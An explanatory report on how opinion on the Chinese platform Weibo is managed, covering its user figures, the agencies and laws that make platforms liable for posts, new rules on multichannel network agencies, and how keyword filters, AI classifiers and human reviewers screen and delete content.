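# How public opinion is managed on Weibo: rules, automated moderation, AI-driven manipulation and opinion simulation

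## Weibo and the bodies that manage opinion on it

Weibo is a Chinese social media platform, similar to X (formerly Twitter), where people and organisations post short public messages. The internet company Sina launched it in August 2009. Its operator, Weibo Corporation, is based in Beijing and listed on Nasdaq and in Hong Kong. Chinese users go there to argue about news, from celebrity divorces to accusations against officials. What they see and say depends on the law, the company's decisions, official messaging and, increasingly, artificial intelligence.

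Weibo's *Form 20-F* for 2025, the annual report it files with the American securities regulator, gives 567 million monthly users in December 2025 and 252 million on an average day. 凤凰网's *微博发布2026年Q3财报* (2026), a Chinese news portal's account of the latest quarterly results, gives 551 million monthly users for September 2026, down from the 578 million Weibo announced for September 2025. Average daily users fell slightly over the same period, from 257 million to 254 million. These figures count accounts, so a person with two accounts is counted twice, and no outside body verifies them.

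A post can hold text, photographs, video or a long article. Anyone can follow anyone else without asking permission, so a film star may have tens of millions of followers and follow almost nobody. Followers can comment under a post or repost it to their own followers with a remark. Weibo puts an orange V on the profile pictures of individuals whose identity it has verified, and a blue V on those of verified organisations. Users mark a topic by putting hash signs around a phrase, which lets others search for it with one click. The trending list, often called the hot search list, is a public ranking of topics that Weibo calculates from current searches. Advertisers can buy labelled places on it.

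These features make Weibo more important to public controversies than private messaging, although far more people use WeChat, the country's dominant messaging app. A WeChat message goes to a contact or a group, and outsiders cannot see it or count how many people are discussing the same thing. On Weibo, a stranger can find a post, see how popular it is and pass it on. If a well-known account reposts a complaint from someone with forty followers, and enough people then search for it, the trending list shows it to users who follow neither of them. Newspapers, ministries and companies also have accounts, so everyone can see whether the accused party has answered.

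Officials can see all this as well. In *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu examined 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 and found millions that discussed explicit corruption allegations or collective action such as strikes and demonstrations. Heavier use of Weibo was correlated with more strikes and protests, but not with more large-scale conflicts. The correlation doesn't show how many of those people would have protested anyway. Qin, Strömberg and Wu also judged social media effective for monitoring officials, which gives the central government a reason to leave some complaints up.

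### From the open years to standing rules

In July 2009, after deadly riots in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, the authorities shut down most of China's early microblogging services. Sina launched Weibo a month later. Runfeng He, a correspondent for the state broadcaster CCTV who studied the platform as a fellow of Oxford's Reuters Institute in 2014, writes in *How does the Chinese government manage social media?* that Sina won permission by assuring the authorities that it would control the flow of information. But in Weibo's first years, the company helped contentious stories spread because they brought in users. By the end of 2012, China had some 300 million microbloggers, and Weibo had become the "epicenter of Chinese public life", according to the website China-US Focus. This period was open only compared with what came before and after. Sina closed the artist Ai Weiwei's account in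 March 2010, after he had used it to seek information about the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, and in the spring of 2012 the platform switched off all comments for three days.

In 2013 the authorities tightened control of Weibo, starting with prominent commentators, the verified users with huge followings known in China as "big Vs". On 10 August Lu Wei, who ran the state internet office now known as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), met a group of them and got them to agree to "seven bottom lines", including the socialist system, the national interest and the truth of information. Ten days later the police opened a campaign against online crime and arrested several people for spreading rumours, and by mid-November the authorities had acted against at least 100,000 Weibo accounts. The official count of microblog users fell from 331 million in June to 281 million in December. Runfeng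 He blames the crackdown for the fall, though WeChat was also growing and may have drawn users away anyway. He also observed that officials were moving from censorship alone to a mixture of censorship and counter-messaging, and from improvised measures to institutions. Later practice supports his observation. The CAC issued standing rules for microblogs in 2018, and Weibo now uses AI to review uploads. The Party has courted influential users as well as disciplining them. *Managing Digital Contention in China* describes a "Digital United Front" meant to bring them into bodies such as the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory assembly.

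### Who does what

The Communist Party's Publicity Department, usually called the propaganda department in English, sets the political line with its local branches. They decide which subjects the news media should stress, play down or leave alone. The CAC turns much of that line into rules and enforces them on internet companies. It is both a government regulator and a Party office, and it can also share officials with the Publicity Department. When Lu Wei met the big Vs, for example, he was also a deputy head of the department. The CAC can tell Weibo to limit or remove content, fine the company, or suspend part of the service. It also runs yearly "Clear and Bright" campaigns against the kinds of online misconduct it has chosen to target that year. Its local offices supervise platforms more closely. A platform that wants to add a feature through which users could discuss news or organise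 action must first report it to the local office for a security assessment.

The police investigate users whom they suspect of a crime, such as fabricating information that causes serious public disorder, and the Ministry of Public Security can order an internet provider to block an entire website. Other agencies have narrower powers. For example, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology licenses internet businesses, and the state secrets administration can have sites blocked for leaks.

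Weibo's own software and staff do most of the daily work. They review and remove posts, penalise accounts and run the trending list. The company tells investors that it cannot effectively control everything its users publish, and that video, live streaming and chat groups are much harder to control than text. It also warns them that official standards can change and leave its existing controls inadequate. Weibo therefore has a commercial reason to delete more than it has been asked to, since it may be fined or have its service suspended for a post it wrongly publishes, while wrongly deleting one only annoys a user.

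State media and local governments manage opinion mostly by publishing. *Managing Digital Contention in China* examines how the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, responded to the 20 largest public opinion incidents of 2016, and treats its coverage as a way of mediating and demobilising discontent alongside deletion. Government bodies have built up their own presence on Weibo since 2011. State agencies had 180,000 profiles by the end of 2014, according to MERICS (2020), a German research institute on China. Local governments are often the subject of complaints, and a county may want an accusation to disappear when the central government wants to know about corrupt county officials.

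### Guidance, monitoring, moderation and censorship

Public opinion guidance is the Party's policy of steering the media and public discussion towards its own positions. In *Guidance of Public Opinion*, Bandurski traces the phrase to the Party's criticism of its former leader Zhao Ziyang after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests of June 1989. The leadership had concluded that a lax press policy had fed the unrest by letting state newspapers sympathise with the students. From the start, editors were expected to promote Party policy, persuade readers who disagreed, and keep out news that did not serve the Party, which is why the China Media Project, a research group that studies the Chinese press, calls guidance a vital component of prior censorship. The policy first applied to journalists and has since spread to the public. The CAC's 2017 rules on chat groups required users as well as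 providers to adhere to "correct guidance".

Opinion monitoring (*yuqing jiance*) is the systematic collection and analysis of online posts to warn officials or companies of a rising controversy. *Yuqing* means public opinion or sentiment, and *jiance* means monitoring. Monitoring changes nothing on the platform by itself, but those who receive a warning may investigate the complaint, answer it or try to have it removed.

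Moderation is any decision to block, delete, demote or label a post, or to penalise an account, whatever the reason. Censorship is the suppression of expression because of its political or social content, at the demand of the state or in anticipation of that demand. The two overlap, and the same employee may do both with the same tool. Deleting an advertisement for a fake investment scheme is only moderation, while deleting an accurate report of a strike because the CAC would object is also censorship. Chinese law does not separate the two, and Weibo's list of forbidden content names obscene, fraudulent and "reactionary" material in the same sentence. The company does use the word "censorship" when it describes its business risks to investors.

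Guidance and manipulation are harder to distinguish. Staff of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), a US government body that monitors human rights there, translated a Chinese trade article on guidance. Their introduction to the translation, *Grasp the Techniques of Mastery and Guidance of Public Opinion* (2005), describes the article as part of a campaign to justify using officials "to manipulate public opinion". That usage condemns the whole policy in advance. For describing how Weibo works, it is more useful to define manipulation narrowly, as influence that depends on hiding something the audience would want to know, such as who is speaking or how many people really agree. By this definition, a signed editorial in the *People's Daily* is guidance without manipulation. An official who defends the county government while posing as an ordinary resident is doing both. A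 cosmetics firm that hires a thousand accounts to attack a rival is manipulating opinion for reasons unrelated to the Party's line.

### What the software does

Two kinds of program recur throughout the system. One is the classifier, which learns from examples that people have labelled and then assigns content to categories, such as permitted and prohibited. It typically gives each post a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a post is blocked or goes to a human reviewer. A lower threshold catches more prohibited posts but also more permitted ones.

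A language model is an AI system, trained on a very large body of text, that can write, classify and answer questions in ordinary language. An operator can describe a rule to it in words instead of collecting thousands of labelled examples. The same model can summarise a debate or write a hundred comments in different voices, so it is useful to moderators and to the people they are trying to stop. Weibo's search tool uses language models to summarise what users are saying about trending topics. Neither a language model nor a program trained on labelled examples can tell from the wording of an accusation alone whether it is true.

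### One complaint, from first post to official statement

To see how the parts work together, suppose a woman in a county town photographs a new villa and writes on Weibo that it belongs to the head of the county land bureau, whose salary could not have paid for it.

The company acts first. Its software checks the text and pictures as she uploads them, finds no reason to block them, and lets the post through to her few dozen followers. Then a journalist with an orange V reposts it and asks the land bureau for an answer, and comments multiply. The county's publicity office, which pays for opinion monitoring, receives an alert that evening. Local officials may now complain to Weibo or ask the internet regulator's local office to step in.

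Weibo's moderators can then leave the post alone, remove it from search results, close the comments or delete it. Taking down one photograph because it shows the home address of the official's children is moderation on grounds most platforms would recognise, but removing the whole post because a corruption story is unwelcome that week is censorship, even if the authorities have not asked for it. The CAC or its local office can also make the decision for the company by issuing an order.

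In this case the post survives the night, and by morning so many people are searching for the villa that the topic enters the trending list. The land bureau chief insists the house is his brother's and goes to the police. The police can look for the author through the identity details Weibo must collect, although the company admits it has not managed to verify all its users. If they conclude that she knowingly spread a falsehood that caused serious public disorder, she could face up to five years in prison. Even if they don't, a police visit may frighten her into deleting the post.

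By now the Party's propaganda authorities have an interest in the outcome. They may tell news outlets to wait for the official version, while a state newspaper publishes a commentary urging the county to investigate promptly and the public not to jump to conclusions. On the third day the county government posts a statement from its blue V account, saying that it has suspended the bureau chief and that an inquiry is under way. State media repost the statement, which then appears above the original complaint when people search for the villa.

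Another complaint might skip several of these stages or go through them in a different order. The rank of the accused matters a great deal. The central government can benefit when a county bureau chief is exposed, but a similar accusation against a national leader would probably not get past the first automated check.

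## The rules that make platforms responsible for what users post

Weibo's software checks a photograph like the one of the villa before anyone complains, because Chinese law makes the company responsible for what its users publish. A platform must look for forbidden posts and remove them without waiting for an order. The state therefore doesn't need enough officials to read everything. It writes broad rules and punishes companies that break them, and the companies hire the staff and build the software. *Censorship Practices of the People's Republic of China* (Green, Sprott and colleagues, 2024), a study for a US congressional commission, concludes that this liability has driven internet companies to police themselves.

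Batke and Edelson point out in *Service-Level Censorship* that platforms all over the world remove posts to comply with local law. They find China's list of illegal content unusual because it is far longer than the American one and often vague.

### The Cybersecurity Law

The general duty comes from the Cybersecurity Law, which China's legislature passed in 2016 and amended in October 2025. The amendments took effect on 1 January 2026 and are included in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The law applies to "network operators" such as Weibo, meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services on one.

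Under Article 49, an operator must manage the information its users publish. When it discovers a post that laws or administrative regulations prohibit, it must immediately stop transmitting the post, delete it or take a similar measure, prevent it from spreading, keep a record, and report it to the authorities. Under Article 52, if the authorities find such a post first, they tell the operator to remove it, and the operator must comply.

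Article 49 also requires operators to strengthen their management of users' posts, and the CAC's own rules require them to inspect content in real time. Without these requirements, a company that never looked for prohibited content might escape a duty that applies only to content it "discovers". App stores have a lighter burden because they must act against a prohibited app only if they know about it. According to Batke and Edelson, the government can hold a company liable for illegal content even if the company didn't know in advance that it was illegal.

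The law's list of forbidden conduct includes inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred, spreading pornography, and fabricating false information to disrupt the economic or social order. The law also forbids using networks in ways that endanger the nation's "reputation, or interests". Users who publish such material face punishment under other laws, so the platform is liable in addition to the user.

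An operator that leaves prohibited posts up can be fined up to 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million. According to *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the amendments to the law specified the penalties for different breaches but didn't change operators' duties. They also widened the government's power to act against people and organisations abroad.

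### Encouraged, undesirable and illegal content

The CAC's content provisions, in force since March 2020, give moderators more detailed guidance. Hao translates them in full in *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*. "Ecological governance" means keeping the internet wholesome by official standards, and the provisions divide content into three classes for this purpose.

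The first is content that the state encourages, such as posts that spread Xi Jinping Thought, explain Party policy, show the highlights of economic and social development, or present a favourable picture of Chinese culture to the world. Posts that answer public concerns and help people "reach consensus" also count, so a county government's statement about the villa could qualify.

The rules list eleven kinds of illegal content. Some are fairly easy to recognise, such as pornography or incitement to terrorism. Others depend heavily on who is judging, such as harming "the honor or interests of the State", distorting the deeds of heroes and martyrs, or spreading rumours that disturb the economic and social order. The list also includes insults, slander and invasions of privacy, and ends with anything else that laws or administrative regulations prohibit.

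Undesirable content, which Hao translates as "adverse", falls between the two. The nine kinds include exaggerated headlines, celebrity gossip, sexual innuendo, gore and regional discrimination. "Improperly commenting on" natural disasters and major accidents is also undesirable, but the provisions don't define "improperly". The list ends with any content that has an adverse impact on the online environment, which is even more open-ended than the last item in the other list.

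A platform must not carry illegal content. It must "prevent and reject" undesirable content, and it may not show any in prominent places, which include home pages, pop-up windows, popular recommendations and the trending list. The CAC encourages platforms to fill those places with content from the encouraged class. When a platform finds illegal or undesirable content, it must act at once, keep a record and report it. The provisions don't specify what action to take on undesirable content, so Weibo could presumably demote a post with a misleading headline instead of deleting it.

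The provisions also require a platform to put a named person in charge of content, employ enough qualified staff for its size, review comments, inspect posts in real time and prepare for emergencies. The platform must give users an easy way to complain, keep a credit system for accounts and write an annual report on its content management. If a user posts something illegal, the platform must penalise the account, with measures ranging from a warning to restricted functions to closure.

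The State Council's basic regulation on internet services, which ranks above the CAC's provisions, may become stricter. DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University, gives its text in *Internet Information Service Management Measures* (2000). In July 2026 the CAC (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026) published a second draft revision of the regulation and invited comments until 2 August. The draft counts the hyping of major policies, emergencies and major legal cases as undesirable content. It would also require platforms to stop transmitting undesirable content immediately, as they must with illegal content. More political discussion would then count as undesirable, and platforms would have less room to demote it instead of removing it.

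### Services that could mobilise people

Some duties apply only to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". The phrase comes from a 2018 regulation on security assessments, which China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, lists alongside that year's rules for microblogs. A service meets the test if it gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could get people to take part in a particular activity. The regulation names microblogs, forums, chat groups, short video and live streaming. The test depends on what people could do with the service, so a recipe website with a discussion forum would meet it even if nobody there ever mentioned politics.

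A company must carry out a security assessment, or hire someone to do it, before launching such a service or adding such a feature. It needs a new assessment if a change in technology or a jump in user numbers greatly increases the service's influence, or if illegal content spreads in a way that shows its controls are inadequate. The CAC's local offices and the police can also demand an assessment in writing. The assessment includes identity checks, the storage of user logs, the filtering of illegal content and the handling of complaints. The company then sends its report to the local internet regulator and the police, who may inspect its premises.

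Rules on recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what to show each user, have used the same test since March 2022. The official text, 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), shows that the CAC issued them together with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. An earlier draft had left administration to the CAC, according to the commentary in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

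A provider that meets the test must file details of its algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of starting the service. It must state the type of algorithm, explain where it uses the algorithm and attach its own assessment. The consultancy Asia Growth Partners traces the filing requirements in China's later AI regulations, including the regulation on labelling AI-made content, to these provisions.

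A provider that discovers illegal information has the same duties as under the Cybersecurity Law, according to a translation by the law firm Sidley (2022). For undesirable content, the provider must follow the 2020 provisions. It must also control the tags that record each user's interests. For example, it may not save a forbidden keyword as an interest and recommend posts based on it. Recommendation systems ordinarily learn to offer more of whatever someone reads, so Weibo must prevent its own from doing this with banned subjects.

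### Names and locations

The Cybersecurity Law requires platforms to obtain users' real identities before letting them publish, though users can still post under a nickname. On Weibo this usually means giving a phone number, which Chinese operators sell only to people who show identification. The authorities can order a platform that serves unidentified users to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they fine it between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan and may suspend or close the service. Weibo's annual report for 2023 also describes a duty to check that the information on public accounts matches the owner's real identity, and a ban on illegally transferring such accounts.

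In April 2022 Weibo began showing each user's location, based on their internet address, on profiles and under comments. It shows the province for users in mainland China and the country or region for those elsewhere, and users can't switch it off. A CAC regulation made such displays compulsory across platforms that August. Readers, including the land bureau chief, can therefore see whether the woman accusing him is posting from his province.

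In October 2023 Weibo and other major platforms announced that they would display the real names of people who run accounts with more than 500,000 followers and post about subjects such as politics and finance. This makes it easier to hold influential commentators to account for false claims, but also easier for people to retaliate when a commentator accurately criticizes them.

The draft revision of July 2026 would require platforms to recheck existing accounts from time to time, using identity numbers or the state's online identity service for suspicious ones. Platforms would also have to act against accounts that don't match their owners' identities or that nobody has used for more than six months, first by sending a reminder and later, if necessary, by closing them. The draft would also forbid people from helping others avoid identification.

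### The agencies behind popular accounts

Many popular accounts have a business behind them. A multichannel network, or MCN, is an agency that plans, produces, distributes or promotes content for account owners, or finds work for them. One agency may run hundreds of accounts that look independent. *制造对立、渲染悲情 MCN灰产如何影响网络舆论生态* (王, 2026), a report for China's state radio, describes linked accounts that posted videos of delivery riders in distress and led sympathetic viewers to private live streams that sold jade. In one video, a rider carrying a baby begged his landlord for more time to pay the rent, and a jade dealer helped him. The delivery company Meituan found that some of the "riders" had never registered with it.

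The CAC and four other government bodies issued provisions on these agencies on 29 May 2026, and the provisions have been in force since 1 September. They followed a consultation that Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates to January and February 2025. A report by the technology news site 钛媒体, *全链条治理流量造假、网络暴力，今日起互联网新规正式施行*, describes the provisions as the first Chinese regulation devoted to such services.

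Article 17, which 内蒙古新闻网's *MCN机构批量打造“单身离异带娃”骗打赏 公安网安部门依规对“主播+机构”开展打击* (2026) reproduces in Chinese, bans 11 practices when agencies or their signed accounts use them to disrupt online services or seek improper gains:

1. Confusing the public by manufacturing topics, forging or inventing material, or splicing clips together, or misleading it by maliciously collecting and rehashing negative information and old news.
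2. Stirring up users' emotions, setting groups or regions against each other, or creating negative topics that divide people.
3. Making money in ways that may harm minors or that demean people with disabilities, or letting signed accounts do so.
4. Inventing backgrounds, plots or personas for false or misleading marketing.
5. Faking views, ratings, votes or sales, or publishing near-identical content in bulk.
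6. Promoting goods or services that damage the image of the Party, the government or the armed forces, or that are fake, unsafe or in breach of intellectual property rights.
7. Showing the details of crimes, or hyping social controversies, emergencies and disasters, in violation of state rules.
8. Organising, inciting, joining or assisting online abuse that breaks the law.
9. Promoting bad values, unhealthy lifestyles or vulgar tastes.
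10. Failing, as an agency, to manage the content of its accounts as laws and contracts require.
11. Violating any other relevant law, regulation or state rule.

*China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules* (Zheng, 2026), a report in the *South China Morning Post*, quotes the first item's ban on "maliciously collecting and rehashing negative information" separately from the part about misleading the public. In the Chinese text, the condition about misleading the public comes at the end of the clause and appears to apply to both negative information and old news. The clause is therefore narrower than the quotation suggests, but it doesn't require the information to be false. If an agency's account compiled six accurate reports about one county's land deals, a moderator would have to decide whether it had acted maliciously and whether readers would be misled.

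The 11 bans apply only to agencies and the accounts that have signed with them. They wouldn't cover the woman who photographed the villa, but the Cybersecurity Law and the 2020 provisions would still apply to her post.

Each agency must check the identities of the people whose accounts it manages, and the account page must prominently show the agency's name. Platforms have to sign agreements with agencies and report them to the provincial regulator. CADE's *China introduces new rules for online content distribution services* explains that a platform can warn an agency that breaks the rules, limit its accounts, stop it from earning money or blacklist it. Platforms must report the more serious measures to the provincial authorities and suspected crimes to the police. The authorities can also fine an agency between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, according to *多娃彩妞来普法 动静说法Q&A丨互联网信息内容多渠道分发服务机构违规操作，会被怎么罚*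 (2026), a legal guide from the provincial broadcaster 贵州广播电视台.

This extends the principle behind platform liability to agencies. The regulator holds Weibo responsible for the agency, and both Weibo and the regulator can hold the agency responsible for its accounts. The video platform Kuaishou told 王 that it now penalises agencies and accounts together when violations cluster around them, and uses device and behaviour data to find accounts under common control.

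### From summons to closure

Regulators often begin by summoning a company's managers, telling them what is wrong and demanding that they fix it. The Cybersecurity Law allows provincial or higher authorities to do this when they find a significant security risk or incident. Under the 2020 content provisions, a city's internet regulator can also summon a platform for violations such as putting undesirable content on its home page or lacking a proper complaints channel. The regulator issues a warning and sets a deadline. If the platform refuses to comply, or the case is serious, the regulator orders it to suspend updates. Weibo has had to suspend its trending list in this way.

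Failing to remove illegal content carries heavier penalties, which the amended Cybersecurity Law divides into three levels.

| Breach | Fine for the company | Fine for each person directly responsible | Other measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Optional, 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | None | Order to correct, warning and public criticism |
| Serious, or the company refuses to correct it | 500,000 to 2 million yuan | 50,000 to 200,000 yuan | Authorities may suspend business, close the site or app, or revoke licences |
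| Exceptionally severe impact or consequences | 2 million to 10 million yuan | 200,000 to 1 million yuan | Authorities order suspension, closure or loss of licences |

For a company of Weibo's size, a suspension is probably a bigger threat than even the largest fine, because it can't sell advertising on the service while it is suspended. Personal fines give managers their own reason to be careful. Violations also go into public credit records, and the 2020 provisions allow regulators to bar serious offenders from the industry.

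For a formal penalty, regulators must open a case, gather evidence, hold a hearing or interview, issue a decision, enforce it and close the file, according to China Justice Observer's (2017) summary of the 2017 rules. A summons is quicker, and a company that wants to keep its licence has little reason to argue.

Besides relying on complaints, regulators have sought to test platforms' compliance directly. Batke and Edelson report that, according to Chinese government purchasing records, the CAC hired an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2020 to develop an automated testing system. The system was to post forbidden material on commercial platforms and measure how they responded. A forbidden post could therefore count against Weibo even if no ordinary user has seen it.

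In periodic campaigns, the CAC or a local office concentrates this effort on a few problems, announcing which practices it will target and for how long. Platforms search their own services for examples, and officials check the results and publicise cases. The CAC's yearly national campaign in 2022 included tighter supervision of MCNs, according to a state television report, *China tightens multi-channel networks regulations* (Zhao, 2022). *China tightens online news* (Aliyeva, 2026) describes a local campaign in Beijing in January 2026 against gathering or publishing news without a licence and against sensational headlines.

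A campaign usually enforces existing rules, but it changes which content is riskiest for a platform to leave online that month. It can also be a trial run for permanent rules. Agencies were a campaign target in 2022, four years before they became subject to their own provisions. In December 2025 the CAC published a list of 13 kinds of misconduct by owners of large accounts, including vulgar jokes, invented personal stories and staged videos without a disclaimer. According to China Daily, the CAC intended the list to strengthen routine management of these accounts.

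Officials also explain new rules to companies in person. The day before the MCN provisions took effect, Zhejiang province's internet regulator called platforms and agencies to a meeting in Hangzhou, went through the text and handed out self-inspection checklists. 浙江在线's *浙江召开《互联网信息内容多渠道分发服务管理规定》宣贯会* (2026) reports that officials strictly forbade the 11 practices but also asked for a graded response that starts with gentler measures.

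### Why companies remove more than the text requires

In mid-2023 official cremation statistics began to disappear from Chinese government websites and social media platforms. Batke and Edelson explain that the figures contradicted official claims about the death toll, because they showed a huge jump in cremations after the government abruptly ended its zero-COVID policy. The 2020 provisions do not specifically forbid sharing accurate government statistics, but a nervous moderator could treat them as harmful to the interests of the state, or a post about them as an improper comment on a disaster.

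The authorities may have ordered some or all of these removals, so we can't tell from this case how much the platforms did on their own initiative. But a platform could have seen the risk without an order. Once officials had taken the figures off their own websites, a company that left them up would have had to defend its reading of a vague rule to the authorities who decide what the rule means.

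The authorities send companies instructions about particular cases but don't give them a complete list of forbidden words. Studies have found that blocklists differ between companies and change over time, which suggests that each company largely writes its own. Batke and Edelson think this suits the government, because a platform with a full list could excuse any omission by pointing out that the word wasn't on it. A platform that isn't sure what is forbidden may delete anything that seems close.

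Weibo can have a commercial reason to delete a post even when it is 99.9% likely to be harmless. Suppose a post has a one in a thousand chance of bringing the company a fine of 50,000 yuan, the bottom of the range for an ordinary breach. The expected cost of leaving it up is 50 yuan, much more than the company will earn from advertising on a post by someone with forty followers. The example is invented, and most missed posts don't lead to fines, but the incentive would be the same with a much smaller risk.

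Platforms sometimes disobey instructions because controversial posts keep users interested, the political scientist Blake Miller found in a study of censored Weibo posts and company chat logs cited by Batke and Edelson. According to Green and colleagues, current Party guidance recommends public engagement and positive publicity, with deletion as a last resort. Local officials often ignore that advice because unrest in their area could damage their careers.

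When the CAC announced the MCN provisions, it explained why it was regulating agencies but not why it chose such flexible wording. In the announcement, reprinted in GMT8 Press' *The State Internet Information Office and four other departments jointly published* (2026), the CAC complained that some agencies and platforms exploit hot topics, create false identities and spread illegal and harmful information. It wanted to prevent such risks through permanent institutions and create "a good online environment".

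The best practical argument for flexible wording is that precise rules go out of date. A representative of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, told 王 that AI can now turn one script into dozens of videos with different pictures, voices and phrasing, so software that looks for similar videos no longer catches them all. A ban on particular tricks would miss new ones in the same way, but a ban on inventing personas for misleading marketing would cover them. Moderators can also check whether a persona is invented, as Meituan did when it looked for the riders in its records. They have no such way to check whether someone collected negative information "maliciously", so they have to guess what the regulator would think.

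## How posts are filtered, reviewed and removed

Weibo's moderators see only some of what users post, because software sorts it first. The company doesn't publish a description of that software, so outsiders have pieced one together from test posts, leaked manuals, former employees and the moderation products that other Chinese companies sell. Much of the most detailed evidence about Weibo itself dates from 2012.

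### Checks before publication

When the woman in the county town uploads her accusation, the first check is probably a search for forbidden words. Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2013) tested this stage in *The Velocity of Censorship* by submitting posts that contained terms from published lists of sensitive words. On 1 August 2012, Weibo refused a post containing the phrase "Secretary of the Political and Legislative Committee" and said it violated the rules. It accepted a post containing "falun", as in the banned religious movement Falun Gong, and blamed a short delay on "server data synchronization", but the post took more than five hours to appear.

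The third post contained the initials of the activist Chen Guangcheng and seemed to go through normally. When the researchers looked for it from another account, they got an error message that it didn't exist. Only its author could see it. An author who doesn't know that a post is hidden has no reason to rephrase it or complain. Batke and Edelson describe a general move on Chinese platforms towards this kind of concealed censorship.

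A plain list of words is crude, so companies have refined it. A worker at a large search engine, quoted by Batke and Edelson, said that "concentration camp" isn't sensitive on its own but becomes so in combination with "Xinjiang". People used to get around filters by replacing a word's characters with others that sound the same. As late as 2015, posts that did this stayed online three times as long as similar posts without it, but by 2021 Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, and Tencent, which owns WeChat, were checking for it. By 2017 WeChat was automatically inspecting images, which also caught users who put forbidden text on photographs. The live-streaming company Huya compares images, sound and text with databases of known violations. Weibo may well do all of this, but these examples come from other companies.

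### Scores and categories

Matching finds only items already on the company's list, so the company needs a classifier to judge anything new. Baidu sells such a system to other companies. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how it works. The system's models score text, pictures, audio and video as users upload them. Depending on the score, the system blocks an item, limits how widely it spreads or queues it for human review. Accounts that repeatedly break the rules build up a risk score and face heavier measures. Clients can set up the system differently for live streams and forum posts.

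This description relies heavily on Baidu's own account of its products, which is better evidence of their purpose than of their accuracy. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) names Weibo among the platforms that have adopted AI moderation but doesn't describe Weibo's models or thresholds.

A language model can do similar work from written instructions. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found such instructions in a dataset on an unsecured server. The dataset was about 300 gigabytes and included 133,000 pieces of content, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system*. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) analyses a small part of it. Each article comes with the same prompt, which tells the model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and put the article into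 one of 38 categories.

Many of the categories are mundane, such as culture and sports. The prompt gives the highest priority to military information, social developments and current affairs. Social developments include emergencies and disputes over people's livelihoods. Examples range from a doctor jailed for fraudulent diagnoses to advice for families whose relatives Shanghai police had detained without charge. Reports about officials sentenced for corruption appeared under both social developments and current affairs, so the model might have put the villa in either.

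The prompt sorts articles by subject, whether or not they are true, and assigning a category doesn't amount to deciding to delete an article. Its stated purpose is opinion monitoring, so a firm that writes alerts for county governments could use it as easily as a platform's censors could. The articles date from roughly February to December 2024, but nobody has established who did the work. The server had a link to Baidu, but Baidu sells cloud services, so it may have belonged to a customer. China Media Project couldn't confirm that the data came from Baidu, although parts of its article treat the company as the owner. Nothing published about the data shows that anyone used the system on live posts, on Weibo or elsewhere.

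### The people who check

The best recent evidence about human review is *Leaked files reveal China is using AI to erase history of Tiananmen* (Xiao, 2025), a report for the Australian broadcaster ABC. Industry insiders gave the ABC more than 230 pages of moderation instructions that platforms had prepared for MCNs, the agencies behind many popular accounts. The documents include 2022 manuals for reviewers at Weibo and Douyin.

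The Weibo manual calls the Tiananmen massacre a "sensitive incident" that must "never be shown", and groups it with a wider ban on criticism of the Communist Party or Xi Jinping. Another document explains that there is no permanent rule book, because government instructions can change daily. One internal memo summarizes the approach as "Delete first. Review later."

At Douyin, software scans every post, and a video that becomes popular or matches a sensitive pattern may go through up to four levels of human review. According to the Douyin manual, even "one banana and four apples in a line" could trigger the algorithm that searches for the "Tank Man" photograph of a man blocking a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square. These instructions to staff are good evidence of what the companies wanted, but they don't show how often the software or the reviewers succeeded.

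Liu Lipeng, a former Weibo moderator, told Xiao that staff were already looking for objects arranged like the tanks before the company had AI to help. Reviewers sent posts they couldn't understand to a group chat for colleagues to discuss. They can't have much time for that on an ordinary day. The search engine worker whom Batke and Edelson cite said frontline reviewers inspect more than 10,000 items a day, which leaves less than three seconds for each in an eight-hour shift.

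Ryan and colleagues examined 100 job advertisements for content reviewers that Chinese companies posted in 2025. Most of the jobs required little more than a bachelor's degree and basic computer skills, and the most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. Employers also wanted "political acumen" and a sense of which news might become sensitive. In many advertisements, they expected reviewers to help improve the moderation software by reporting its false alarms, the posts it missed and new slang. Baidu's product for human reviewers similarly records each decision and adds the results to the model's training data.

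### Deletion after publication

A post that gets through these checks can still be removed later. Zhu and colleagues measured how quickly posts were removed from Weibo in the summer of 2012. They started with 25 users who wrote about sensitive subjects, then added people whom those users often reposted and who had had more than five posts removed. After 15 days they had 3,567 accounts. From 20 July to 8 September their software checked each account about once a minute and collected 2.38 million posts.

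Users also delete their own posts, and in those cases Weibo's server returned a message that the post did not exist. For some missing posts it returned "permission denied" instead. The researchers found no way for a user to cause that message, so they treated it as a sure sign of censorship. By this measure, Weibo censored 4.5% of the posts. Another 8.3% disappeared with the first message, and some of these may also have been censored, so 4.5% is a minimum for these users.

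That figure is a poor guide to how Weibo treated other users, because the researchers had picked people whom Weibo was already censoring. WeiboScope, a University of Hong Kong project that followed about 300,000 accounts with more than 1,000 followers each, recorded 54 "permission denied" posts on 20 July 2012. Zhu and colleagues recorded 1,056 on the same day from about 3,500 accounts. In an earlier random sample, cited in *Toward automatic censorship detection in microblogs* (2014), 16.25% of Weibo messages had disappeared, but these may include spam and posts that users removed themselves.

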